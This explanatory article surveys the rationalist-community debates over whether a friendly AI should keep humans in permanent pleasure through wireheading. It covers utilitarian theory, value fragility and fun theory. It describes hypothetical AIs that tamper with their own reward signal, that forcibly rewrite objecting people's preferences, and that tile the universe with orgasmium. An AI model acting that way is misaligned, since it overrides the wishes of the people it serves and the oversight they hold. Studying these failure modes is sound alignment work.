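# Rationalist-community debates over whether wireheading humans would be acceptable

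## What was the debate about, and who took part?

Between 2007 and 2012, writers on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, argued over whether a benevolent artificial intelligence should keep people in constant pleasure by acting directly on their brains. They called this wireheading. The AI they imagined could keep everyone fed, safe and blissful for as long as the universe lasted. Nobody would suffer or have anything left to do. A few participants thought an AI that brought this about would have done its job perfectly, but most thought it would have destroyed nearly everything worth having.

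The word "wireheading" comes from the science fiction writer Larry Niven. In his 1969 novella, first printed in the magazine *Galaxy* as *The Organleggers*, a man is found dead in a locked apartment with a device plugged into his skull, apparently starved while it stimulated the pleasure centre of his brain. AISafety.info, an educational site about AI risk, traces the term to 1950s experiments in which laboratory rats pressed a lever to send current to their brains, but those experiments predate the word.

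AI researchers also use "wireheading" for a machine that tampers with its own reward signal, setting it to the maximum and ignoring the task it was supposed to track. AISafety.info distinguishes this from an AI that is told to make humans happy and does something similar to them, for instance by giving them large doses of heroin. The blog debate was mainly about wireheading humans.

### An electrode, a simulated life and a higher baseline

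Participants often conflated three technologies that a person might refuse for quite different reasons. If a chemist who had spent ten years on one problem received an electrode that stimulates pleasure, she would feel rapture whether or not she ever solved it, and with enough current she might stop thinking about chemistry at all. In a simulated life full of pleasant events, she would watch her experiment succeed and collect her prize, though neither would be real. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a device of this second kind in 1974. His "experience machine" gives a person any experience they like while they float in a tank.

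The remaining possibility is to raise her hedonic set point, the level of mood a person tends to return to after good or bad events. She keeps working in a real laboratory, and success still pleases her more than failure, but her worst days feel as good as her best ones do now.

Someone who cares about contact with reality has reason to refuse the electrode and the simulation, but so far no reason to refuse the higher set point. Someone who dreads monotony might accept the simulation and still refuse the electrode. An argument against "wireheading" that does not specify the technology can therefore be sound for one of these technologies and not apply to the others.

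LessWrong's reference page gives two senses of "wireheading", which did not help much to settle whether it would be acceptable. The narrow sense is artificial stimulation of the brain to produce pleasure, usually by electric current. The expanded sense covers any method that directly maximizes a good feeling while failing to realize what people value. In that sense wireheading is a mistake by definition, so a hedonist, who holds that the good feeling is what has value, could never favour it. The narrow sense leaves the moral question open because it describes only a way of producing pleasure or reward, by acting on the brain directly without the events that normally cause it.

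"Pleasure or reward" is a necessary hedge, because an animal may work for more current even if the current doesn't feel good. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman allowed that stimulation might produce desire without enjoyment, then assumed that engineers could work out what they were stimulating and aim for pleasure. Most of the moral argument needs that assumption, because without it even hedonists have no reason to want the electrode.

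### Friendly AI and two kinds of utilitarianism

The community used "friendly AI", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, to mean a very powerful AI built to act for humanity's good. Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist who wrote most of the posts that started the debate. A friendly AI needs some account of what humanity's good is, and he did not want its programmers to write one by hand. In 2004 he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, to the extent that their improved wishes agreed. This proposal does not settle whether wireheading is acceptable. The AI should provide it if people would ask for it on reflection, but people can still disagree about what counts as reflection. For example, if the AI worked out what people would want once they had felt the bliss, it is unclear whether it would be informing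 them or altering them.

Many participants came to the question as utilitarians. *My main problem with utilitarianism*, a sceptical post on LessWrong, describes acceptance of utilitarianism in the community as almost universal. That is one blogger's impression, not a survey, but it explains why the community spent so long debating a conclusion that most people found repellent. Utilitarians judge acts by the total good they produce, but they disagree about what counts as good.

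Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that the right act maximizes total pleasure minus total suffering. It rests on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* calls normative hedonism, the claim that all and only pleasure has value and all and only pain has disvalue. The entry distinguishes this from motivational hedonism, the claim that only pleasure or pain motivates us. Neither claim implies the other, since people might pursue only pleasure even if other things also have value, or want many things even if only pleasure has value.

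Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act best satisfies what people prefer. A hedonistic utilitarian adds up pleasure minus suffering over every moment of every life and picks the act with the largest total. A preference utilitarian instead gives each possible state of the world a score for each person, higher for states that person prefers, and adds up the scores. These scores can depend on parts of the world the person will never hear about, whereas pleasure and suffering depend only on what goes on in the person's head.

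Preference utilitarians also have to decide whose preferences count, and from when. Kaufman specified current preferences. He noted that if future ones counted too, an AI could wirehead someone by force and then cite that person's new and stronger wish for the stimulation to continue. Yet he also thought it mattered a great deal whether the future held ten billion happy people or several orders of magnitude more, and those people do not yet exist to have preferences.

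### Hedons and utilons

LessWrong had informal units for the two quantities. A hedon measures pleasure; a utilon measures how strongly someone prefers an outcome.

Suppose a mother must choose between two futures, in both of which she will never see her son again and will forget having chosen. In one he is alive and well, but a false report convinces her that he has died. In the other he has died, and cheerful forged letters keep arriving in his handwriting. Say the false report costs her 100 hedons over her lifetime and the letters bring her 100. Most mothers would still choose the future in which the son lives. Measured in her own hedons the forged letters win by 200, and measured in her utilons they lose. (The case does not refute hedonistic utilitarianism, which would count the son's pleasures too. It shows only that one person's two scales can rank the same futures in opposite orders.)

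For anyone who does not want it, wireheading offers the most hedons of any option and perhaps very few utilons. The sceptical post on utilitarianism lists, among the assumptions of the community's favoured version, that people are happier when they get more utilons. This is roughly true in everyday life, so a utilitarian can go for years without having to say which unit matters. They have to choose when considering a machine that supplies only pleasure.

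Neither hedons nor utilons are real measurements. According to the wiki page on hedons at the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, no standardized metric exists and people assign hedons to experiences very loosely. Multiplying all of someone's utilons by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they describe. Utilons therefore have no natural zero or scale, so one person's cannot simply be added to another's. Multiplying one person's utilons by a hundred would make them dominate the sum without changing what that person wants. Commenters also used "utilon" in different senses. Some meant whatever a person would actually choose, others what is good for that person, and others what is good from an impartial point of view.

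The terms "terminal value" and "complexity of value" also recur throughout the debate. A terminal value is something valued for itself and not as a means to something else. For most people money is only a means, while a friend's company may be valued for its own sake. Yudkowsky wrote a post on this distinction, dated 15 November 2007 on the LessWrong mirror GreaterWrong (2007), a week before his first post on happiness. Hedonists accept only one terminal value, while their opponents accept several. Complexity of value is the claim that humans have many terminal values, which cannot be reduced to one simple quantity.

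Orgasmium, also called hedonium, is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and nothing else. LessWrong's entry describes a uniform substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss, that an AI programmed to maximize happiness might tile the universe with. Maximizing total pleasure leads to this outcome if nothing requires the AI to keep humans around to experience it.

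### The blogs and the posts

Overcoming Bias began in 2006 as a group blog on errors of reasoning. Its main writers were the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who posted almost daily. In early 2009 Yudkowsky and others launched LessWrong, a community site where any member could post and readers voted posts and comments up or down, and his older essays moved there. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked on friendly AI, backed both sites. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Its staff and donors saw what a superintelligent machine should do with humanity as a design problem that they expected somebody would have to solve.

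Much of the arguing happened underneath the posts, in threads that ran to a hundred comments or more. These are the main posts, with their dates of publication:

- 22 November 2007: Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), on Overcoming Bias
- 19 December 2008: *High Challenge*, from Yudkowsky's series on what would make a very long life worth living
- 1 January 2010: *Are wireheads happy?*, by Scott Alexander
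- 25 January 2010: *Welcome to Heaven*, by denisbider
- 26 January 2010: Kaj Sotala's *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010)
- 30 January 2010: *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, by Wei Dai
- 3 February 2010: *A Much Better Life?*, by Psychohistorian
- 3 February 2010: *David Pearce on Hedonic Moral realism*, by Roko
- 11 June 2011: Luke Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011)
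- 18 June 2011: *Why No Wireheading?*, by an author whose account no longer exists
- 29 June 2012: *Hedonic vs Preference Utilitarianism in the Context of Wireheading*, Kaufman's post as it appeared on LessWrong
- 27 November 2012: *A definition of wireheading*, by Anja

The debate was most intense in the first five weeks of 2010. Sotala posted a reply less than thirteen hours after *Welcome to Heaven*, which drew 246 comments, more than any other post on the list from those weeks. GreaterWrong lists its score as only 27 points, compared with 184 for Alexander's post. Readers have kept voting since then, so the scores are a poor guide to opinion in 2010, but the long thread and low score suggest that people commented to disagree.

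### Who held which position

The plainest case in favour came from denisbider, who wanted a friendly AI to use every available resource to create as many beings as possible and keep them all in permanent bliss. The AI would change the preferences of anyone who objected.

Few went that far, and some who took wireheading seriously rejected compulsion. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, argued only that people who had never felt the bliss should be less sure they would refuse it. When a commenter called rwallace insisted under Sotala's post that nobody may rewire a brain without its owner's informed consent, Wei Dai answered that he had never suggested forcing anyone and that rwallace might be thinking of denisbider. The two had been arguing about different things. The debate involved three separate questions: whether a person would be wise to accept the electrode,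 whether an AI may impose it on them, and whether the universe ought to be full of orgasmium. Someone can consistently say yes to one and no to the others.

The British philosopher David Pearce advocated hedonic abolitionism, a programme to end suffering through biotechnology. Outsiders tended to group him with the advocates of wireheading. *Wirehead Hedonism*, an abolitionist essay subtitled "versus paradise engineering", argues for genetically programmed gradients of lifelong well-being, which would raise people's hedonic set point rather than stimulate their brains with electrodes. Pearce himself argued for the same approach in the comments on Anja's post.

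Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain and later became a psychiatrist, asked whether people and animals with electrodes in their reward centres enjoy the stimulation, a factual question that both camps had skipped. Anja tried to define wireheading in a way that covered rats, drug users, experience machines and self-tampering AIs. Kaufman compared the conclusions about wireheading that follow from the two kinds of utilitarianism.

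Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI and psychology, rejected the idea that a wirehead's later contentment could show that an earlier refusal was mistaken. Muehlhauser, who became the Singularity Institute's executive director later in 2011, wrote against people who thought they could solve the friendly AI problem by programming a superintelligence to maximize pleasure. Both his title and his position echo those of Yudkowsky, who held that happiness is one terminal value among several and said he would refuse the wire however good it felt. Commenters under *Welcome to Heaven* were still linking to Yudkowsky's 2007 post more than two years after he wrote it.

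## Why did Yudkowsky argue that happiness is not enough?

Yudkowsky began *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* with a conversation he had with the futurist Greg Stock, who had argued in a talk that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery with a simulation of it. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be so much more fun that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. He was surprised that this answer seemed to surprise Stock.

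Yudkowsky argued against the view that every human desire comes down to a desire for happiness. This view need not be selfish, since someone can care about other people's happiness too, and it does not require all kinds of happiness to fit on one scale. Yudkowsky asked whether the things that make people happy are worth caring about apart from the happiness they bring.

Yudkowsky granted that moralists often go wrong by caring about things other than happiness. Legislators who outlaw oral sex, for example, would do better to ask only whether people enjoy it. But this shows only that happiness was the right thing to consider in that case. He also granted that people tend to do what makes them happy. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he wants the pain to stop for its own sake, but he may also want to be able to finish the post. An act can therefore bring relief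 or happiness without that being its only purpose. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result that matters in every decision.

Stock's pill makes it possible to test this. A discovery and the joy of making it normally come together, so it is hard to tell which one a scientist is after. The pill supplies the joy alone. A scientist who wanted nothing else would have no reason to prefer the laboratory, but Yudkowsky would still refuse the pill, so he must want something else as well. (Real discoveries also help other people, so the test only works for a discovery with no outside benefit, as a commenter called Toby pointed out.)

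Yudkowsky's intuition was that full value requires both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it. He did not conclude that discoveries or works of art have value by themselves. He imagined a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody would ever see them, and decided that he would not value it.

Yudkowsky then ruled out the possibility that he objected only because knowing about a deception is uncomfortable. He said he would refuse to enter a *Star Trek* holodeck, a simulated world, even if he could take a pill to forget that he was in one. He also cared whether people had reached their situation by their own efforts or someone had secretly arranged it, even if they could never find out. He ended by listing terminal values that included art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship, and said that turning into a pleasure centre in a vat would waste humanity's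 potential.

### How one process could produce many values

Nine days earlier, on 13 November 2007 according to GreaterWrong's archive, Yudkowsky had posted *Thou Art Godshatter*, which explains why human minds contain so many separate drives. The post distinguishes what natural selection favours from what people want. Selection favours genes whose carriers leave more copies of them, through their own offspring or through relatives who share them. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. Hardly anyone wants it for its own sake, and people happily use contraception.

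In principle, a mind could care only about genetic fitness. It would eat because it knew that starving creatures leave no descendants, and it would not want sweets once they became harmful. A woman with such a mind who was past childbearing age would look after her grandchildren until she used more of the family's resources than she contributed, and would then kill herself.

Yudkowsky argued that humans are not like this because of how their brains evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An early brain could not foresee that a child who eats fat now will live through the winter, but it could find fat tasty. Other rewards evolved for sex, building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and finding things out. When hominids became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. Natural selection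 could not redesign the brain around a single explicit goal. An animal that set out to maximize its fitness would also have needed to know a great deal of biology. Without understanding, for instance, how returned favours affect reproduction, it would have done badly. Humans ended up with what Yudkowsky called "a thousand shards of desire", which they follow whether or not this leads to children.

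If this account is right, nobody can argue that reproduction is what people really want. A commenter called Tim argued something close to this under *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, saying that organisms have roughly one terminal value, copying their genomes, and that those which deviate much from it are malfunctioning. Yudkowsky replied that this was a common misconception, because the values are in the organism's brain and the evolutionary causes are in its ancestors. Another commenter suggested that Tim could maximize his fitness by having his DNA built into a pack of customized cockroaches. Tim objected that mutations would soon overwrite the DNA.

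The history of a drive does not show that anyone should endorse it. Yudkowsky wrote that the splintering was a good thing, "though I'm a human who says so", and he was judging it by tastes that the same process had given him. One commenter on a later post said he would edit out his taste for salt and sugar, which he regarded as an accident of history, without much hesitation. The community's page on *complexity of value* allows that only some human values may be morally relevant, and that those may form a small and manageable set. A hedonist could accept all of Yudkowsky's biology and still say that happiness is the only value in that set.

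Even as a description of what people want, the argument also does not rule out hedonism. On Yudkowsky's account, the separate drives began as separate triggers of reward. A hedonist can reply that evolution gave people many ways to get one thing, feeling good, and that an electrode would supply it directly. The evolutionary account is compatible with people wanting the things themselves or wanting only the reward that goes with them, and which is true depends on how brains work now.

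### Why leaving out one value might ruin the rest

Yudkowsky drew his most ambitious conclusion in *Value is Fragile*, which GreaterWrong dates to 29 January 2009. He wrote that the argument relied on three quarters of everything he had posted on Overcoming Bias, and he gave only the end of it. It can be set out like this:

1. Human values have several components. Other kinds of mind will not automatically share them.
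2. Valuable things come about because something that values them works to produce them.
3. If a powerful optimizer's goals lack one component, it will not pursue that component for its own sake. It will also have no reason to correct the omission, because by its own standards nothing is missing.
4. Some components are so important that a future without them is nearly worthless, however much it contains of everything else.
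5. Therefore, if an optimizer whose goals lack one of these components controls the future, the future will be nearly worthless.

Each of his examples removes one component. Without the human dislike of repetition, a mind might replay a single excellent experience forever. Without the requirement that feelings be about something real, it might feel that it had made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend without having done any of these things. Without subjective experience, it might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure this was possible. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

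The claim that values are fragile is different from the claim that they are complex. The wiki defines complexity of value by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Values are complex in this sense if no short program captures them, and fragile if small errors in the program lead to terrible results. A person could have complex values that can be specified with many errors and no terrible result, or a simple goal that any error would ruin.

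A hedonist might respond to step 3 that an AI that cared only about happiness would protect freedom as a means, since people are usually happier when they are free. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a later explanation of the thesis, answers that one should not stop at the first strategy that happens to preserve freedom. A powerful happiness maximizer would look for whatever produces the most happiness, and a large number of brains set to maximum happiness would produce more of it than a free society. This reply seems right, because freedom is a good way of making people happy only while nobody can adjust their brains directly.

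Step 4 is much more doubtful, because it depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose an AI has ten units of resources to divide between pleasure and contact with reality, but its programmers told it to care only about pleasure, so it spends all ten on pleasure. If the value of the future is the product of the two amounts, the best possible future scores 5 × 5 = 25 and this one scores 10 × 0 = 0. But if each component contributes the square root of what is spent on it, and the contributions are added, the best future scores about 4.5 and this one about 3.2, so the same mistake leaves about 70% of the value.

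Yudkowsky's remark about discovery suggests multiplication, since he thought that full value required both the fact and the joy. He did not say how much value either has alone. In his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he is no fan of experience machines but would still give up a lot to have a universe of them rather than a universe of paperclips, the community's stock example of a worthless goal for an AI. Someone who shares that view can reject wireheading and still deny that it would destroy nearly all value.

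### How small an error is enough?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected that the examples all set some component of value to zero, which is a peculiar sort of small difference. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet programs that learn from photographs almost never leave off the nose. Grace thought that omitting boredom was the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, as a child might forget the nose when drawing. Systems that learn values from many examples would make other mistakes, such as weighing satisfaction slightly too heavily against joy, and she did not see why these would be disastrous.

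Her objection seriously weakens the general claim that an AI's values must be exactly right, but it weakens the argument against wireheading much less. An AI told to maximize pleasure gives everything else humans value zero weight, not just a slightly wrong weight, and this is the kind of error that Yudkowsky's examples describe.

Carlsmith agreed with Grace that the examples were "pretty specific", but he noted that Yudkowsky sometimes also made the general claim. Yudkowsky had written that if you began to mutate an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly.

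The best formal support Carlsmith could find for this was an argument called extremal Goodhart. Suppose an AI's goal differs slightly from yours. Over the ordinary range of options, whatever scores well on one goal tends to score well on the other. But a very powerful optimizer searches a far larger range for the option that scores highest on its own goal. If the correlation breaks down in that larger range, a top score on the AI's goal doesn't predict the score on yours. You would then expect about as much value as from an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to anybody.

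This partly answers the point about faces. Searching all possible images for the one that scores highest as a face can end in noise, but a program that generates typical faces doesn't do that search. The argument still assumes that the correlation breaks down, without explaining when or why, and Carlsmith did not think it was conclusive.

Carlsmith was more interested in what the fragility of value would imply about people. Some of his friends think that a universe of repeated bliss, or of experience machines, would be fine. If small differences in values are enough to ruin a future, then by Yudkowsky's values these friends are as dangerous as an AI that makes paperclips, and most humans may be equally dangerous to one another. Even two hedonists might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each would then regard the other's orgasmium as waste. This problem would go away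 if humans would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith called that a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody had yet defended. He thought that plenty of humans would create a far better future than a paperclip-making AI would. If so, some differences in values would not ruin the future, and advocates of fragility still have to explain which ones.

### Could complex values lead to a simple future?

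Wei Dai raised a different difficulty in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. He accepted that human values are complex and that people underestimate this, but he denied that an agent with complex values must want a complex future.

Yudkowsky imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a wish to fill the universe with orgasmium that far outweighs the rest combined. While the alien can't do this, it behaves much like anyone else. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes very simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as ours.

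Wei Dai suggested that humans might resemble the alien more than they realize. Most of what people want matters less once they have enough of it. Suppose that friendship, art and a few other goods contribute at most 100 points each, however much anyone spends on them, and that bliss contributes one point for every star an AI devotes to it. Bliss hardly counts with one star, but with a hundred billion it makes up nearly the whole total, so a person with these values should want almost all of the stars turned into orgasmium. Wei Dai was uncertain whether human values work like this, and whether pleasure is the one that keeps growing, but he said that people ought to find out. If only a few values grow with resources, programmers might get nearly everything they want by giving an AI those few, without having to extract the rest from human brains.

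He had worried about posting this because it might encourage people to cling to one great moral principle. He also said that the argument assumes values add up. If an easily satisfied value instead multiplies one that is not, the AI needs both. Yudkowsky's view that joy and real discovery count fully only together is an example, and anyone who thinks this about pleasure in general has no reason to trade everything else for bliss, however many stars there are. The disagreement therefore depends on how values combine, which is also the unsettled question in step 4 of the fragility argument. Having many values does not by itself imply that someone would reject a universe of orgasmium.

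### What the hedonists answered

Many comments under *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* defend hedonism in one version or another. Some readers made it true by definition. One argued that if someone values a thing for no further reason, that final reason may as well be called happiness. Another reader replied that if everything is about happiness, the word no longer means anything.

A later commenter defended a more substantive version, that every choice comes down to what makes the chooser happiest. When he told a classmate this, the classmate replied that he disliked his job and went to it to support his son. The commenter thought this was no exception, since having the job and a fed son made the classmate happier than having neither. Another reader eventually changed the commenter's mind by pointing out that something can make the world better by your standards without affecting you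 at all, which is the difference between utilons and hedons.

Toby, who had raised the point about outside benefits, gave the most serious reply. He rejected motivational hedonism but believed that happiness, broadly understood, is the only thing that makes a person's life go well. In his view, a man could fight to avoid Stock's pill and still have a better life if somebody slipped it into his drink. Yudkowsky had asked whether people *should* care about anything besides happiness, and Toby complained that Yudkowsky had answered only what he *would* do.

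Toby was right about this. The essay goes from "I wouldn't take the pill" to "my values are not strictly reducible to happiness", which is a conclusion about Yudkowsky. If he was right about his own motives, it rules out motivational hedonism, but not normative hedonism. The evolutionary and fragility arguments don't rule out normative hedonism either, since a hedonist denies that a future of pure pleasure is missing anything valuable.

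Another commenter asked Toby why anyone should believe in this kind of hedonism. Toby replied that almost everything we want makes us happier, and that we usually find we would not want it if it didn't. He suspected that people who say they still would have failed to imagine the case without any happiness in it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky also thought that a discovery needs someone to enjoy it, so he too would expect it to lose value without the joy. Telling the two views apart requires a case that keeps the joy but removes the discovery, such as Stock's pill, and in that case many people's intuitions go against Toby.

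He also thought that things that never affect our minds, such as what someone else does in private, cannot make our lives better. Many people find this plausible, but it is close to what Yudkowsky denied when he refused the holodeck and the pill to forget it. The claim gives people who don't already share the intuition no independent reason to adopt it.

Toby's remaining reason was that the main alternative, counting preferences, counts too many. He and his wife each wanted the other's life to go well, even if they never found out whether it had, and he did not see why this should make a married couple count for twice as much as two single people. Some preferences also rest on false beliefs, like wanting to drive a Ferrari because one thinks it safer. Toby expected that excluding all the bad preferences would lead back to hedonism. These are real problems for preference utilitarianism, but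 Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill did not rest on a false belief. He knew what the pill would do and agreed that it might be more fun than science.

The argument does not refute hedonism as a theory of what is good. But hedonists must still tell people that they are mistaken about their own good, and Toby's reasons are not strong enough to establish that. How much this matters depends on what one wants a friendly AI to do. If most people are like Yudkowsky and reflection does not change them, an AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would not wirehead them, even if nobody had proved hedonism false. Someone who wants the AI to maximize whatever is truly good still has to settle whether hedonism is true.

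A commenter told Toby that the greatest sum of happiness would probably come from turning everyone into wireheads in vats, or from filling the universe with computers that repeatedly simulate a single person in ultimate bliss, and asked whether he thought we should want this. Toby did not answer in the thread. Years later, another reader wrote that he could see no reason not to accept an AI that kept humanity in a simulation of maximum happiness, even if that meant each person sitting in empty white space with their pleasure centres stimulated until the heat death of the universe.

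## What would a good future contain besides pleasure?

Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill left open what he wanted a friendly AI to bring about instead. In December 2008 and January 2009 he answered with more than twenty posts on Overcoming Bias about what would make a very long life in a world without hardship worth living, a subject he called fun theory. His early list of questions, *Fun Theory* (2002), already included whether "blissing out" one's pleasure centre is the highest form of existence.

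Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about fun theory partly for a practical reason. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* quotes his worry that people who cannot imagine a future they would want to live in may not work towards one. Opponents of life extension also often predicted that people who lived for thousands of years would be bored.

Yudkowsky summarized the series on 26 January 2009 in *31 Laws of Fun*, which he addressed to novelists and futurists. He first asked them to picture a typical day for someone already used to utopia. A tired, hungry peasant would be delighted to hear that he need never work again and that the streets are paved with gold, but two months later he might not be having much fun. This exercise works better against idleness than against wireheading, because a good enough electrode would feel as wonderful after two months as on the first day. To reject the electrode, Yudkowsky needed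 to name things that a good life contains and a wirehead's life lacks.

### Challenge

In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky started from the prophecy that machines will one day do all the work and people will avoid boredom by playing computer games. Games contain difficult tasks, so somebody will write programs that take over when a player gets stuck. But having one programmer make a game harder while another makes it easier is wasteful, so designers will make games easy from the start, and everyone will end up staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN".

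Yudkowsky concluded that people should want to replace low-quality work with high-quality work rather than eliminate work. He made an exception for goals that matter only because of the result. If he had spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien superintelligence offered him one for thirty dollars, he would take it, since one patient's suffering outweighs any fun he might have had solving the problem. But that goal is finished once cancer is cured, and a civilization that expects to last for billions of years also needs goals whose pursuit is itself good. He described these as values over four-dimensional states of the world, which include its history, rather than three-dimensional states, which describe a single moment.

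One reader doubted that the distinction mattered, because memories are physically stored in the brain and so are part of the present. On this view, the past would matter only through the traces it leaves. But a runner's brain can be in the same state whether her memory of winning a race is true or false, so anyone who cares whether she won must care about more than her current brain state.

Permanent bliss is an ongoing process too, so Yudkowsky needed a further reason to exclude it. He asked how much of the brain outside the pleasure centres one could remove while still feeling pleasure, and declined to answer. His stated reason was that he did not want to become "a happy blob", which, like his refusal of the pill, is only a preference.

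Yudkowsky used a footrace to describe what he wanted. The other runners must be real, and nobody can have secretly fixed the result. The runner must rely on her own skill and willpower and be conscious of running. A reader objected that nobody designs their own muscles or brain, so no victory is entirely one's own. Yudkowsky replied that he had only called some contests purer than others. A race between robot cars, for example, tests their designers more purely than a footrace tests runners who inherited their legs.

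Another commenter, D. Alex, was fairly wealthy and fit and could have done almost anything for fun, but he had spent just over a thousand hours in three years playing *World of Warcraft*. He thought its appeal came from clear goals and a steady trickle of points, gold and new items, which he compared to wireheading. If he was right, some of what people enjoy in a challenge is the steady rewards, and a game can supply those without being very challenging.

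### Learning something new

Yudkowsky opened *Complex Novelty* with a passage he found "utterly horrifying" from Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a man who lives as a computer program, has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Part of his software changes his passions at random intervals. He has already studied the brain for sixty-seven years, written more than three hundred comic operas and proved new results in mathematics, and each pursuit completely absorbed him while it lasted.

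Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, alters himself to enjoy carving table legs. He is very close to being a wirehead, although he has an activity to occupy him. Yudkowsky objected that the last table leg teaches Peer nothing he had not learned from the others. He argued that if Peer is going to alter himself to enjoy that, he might as well alter himself to enjoy noughts and crosses, or lie on a pillow having endless orgasms.

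Learning uses up novelty, which is a problem if a good future requires novelty. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some positions are impossible to reach. They learn less from a second cube, and a more intelligent person learns the lessons faster. Yudkowsky argued that greater intelligence need not leave people with less fun, since a chimpanzee cannot enjoy the cube at all. The problems worth having are neither trivial nor impossible for the mind that faces them, and as a mind improves, some problems become too easy while others come within reach.

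Yudkowsky then tried to estimate how many enjoyable problems there are. The number of problems a brain can represent grows roughly as 2 to the power N, where N is the brain's size. He supposed that the number of enjoyable ones grew only as N squared, and thought this would still be more than anyone could use before moving on to a larger mind. If N were 10¹⁴, there would be 10²⁸ enjoyable problems, and solving one every second would take about 3 × 10²⁰ years. But he chose the quadratic rate for illustration and had no evidence for it. Many of those problems would also teach the same lesson, as two cubes do, so the number of different lessons could be far smaller.

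Yudkowsky took the Busy Beaver numbers as a hint that deep lessons never run out. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a fixed number of internal states. The Nth Busy Beaver number is the most steps that a machine with N states can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Yudkowsky wrote that the fifth was probably 47,176,870, and an online collaboration proved this in 2024. No single program can compute all the numbers, which suggests an endless supply of facts that no earlier insight covers. He admitted that this was inconclusive, and that spending eternity on slightly larger Turing machines might not be exciting.

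Yudkowsky's readers challenged him on this. One wrote that orgasmium did not horrify him, but proving theorems forever without making his life any easier did. Another predicted that people would eventually copy insights directly from one brain to another. Learning the slow way would then be a pretence, and solving a thousandth invented mathematical problem would be no better than carving a thousandth table leg. This objection is serious because it means two of Yudkowsky's requirements could conflict. The world might offer endless novelty and still have nothing left that anyone needs to find out. A third reader thought Yudkowsky had become too strict about education, and asked whether he wouldn't carve even four legs to have a table.

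### One's own strength, other people and consequences

Hunter-gatherers made their own bows, baskets and flutes, but modern people depend on tools they could not make and do not understand. *Seq Rerun Living By Your Own Strength*, a later summary of Yudkowsky's 22 December 2008 post, grants that civilization currently needs this specialization. A society with power to spare could reverse it, and its members could spend their long lives acquiring abilities of their own. Yudkowsky advised writers to ask what people in a utopia could do for themselves, with their own brains and bodies or with tools they know how to build.

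In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, the blogger Alicorn (2012) used Yudkowsky's laws of fun as a template for describing what she herself would enjoy. She liked tools, and did not want to spend fifty years eating bugs in an artificial savannah while she worked out how to fire clay to cook with. She was happy for others to live that way as long as nobody enforced it. Her objection is a good reason not to treat the laws as a plan for everyone, but it does not help the case for wireheading, since she too wanted to do things.

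Yudkowsky also wanted a good future to contain other real minds. He said it mattered to him whether the person he loved was a human being or a lifelike chatbot with no consciousness, even if he could never tell. In *31 Laws of Fun* he added that other people are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and that we understand them partly by feeling what they feel. An AI that gave everyone an artificially perfect partner would make their lives simpler, which he thought would be a change for the worse.

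Finally, Yudkowsky wanted actions to have lasting consequences. In his view, playing one superb video game after another does not add up to a life story if nothing carries over between them. A reader pointed out that players can learn from games, discuss them and make friends through them. Yudkowsky also thought that a powerful AI should not choreograph people's lives. He suggested that it set up stable rules, the same for everyone, and let people plan for themselves within them.

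The laws were meant for writers as well as for the real world, and what suits one sometimes doesn't suit the other. Yudkowsky noted that a torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than a skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes. One remedy he described would remove the pain that destroys minds but leave ordinary pain, such as a blister from a hot stove. The other would abolish pain entirely. He wrote that fiction could not adopt the second remedy, whatever its merits in reality. A novel in which nobody suffers would probably be dull to read, but this does not show that its world would be dull to live in.

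### The argument for boredom

Of the components of a good future, boredom does the most to exclude wireheading. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, posted on 18 January 2009, places it with sympathy and consciousness at the top of a short list of human qualities. He thought losing any one of these three would lose most of the future's expected value.

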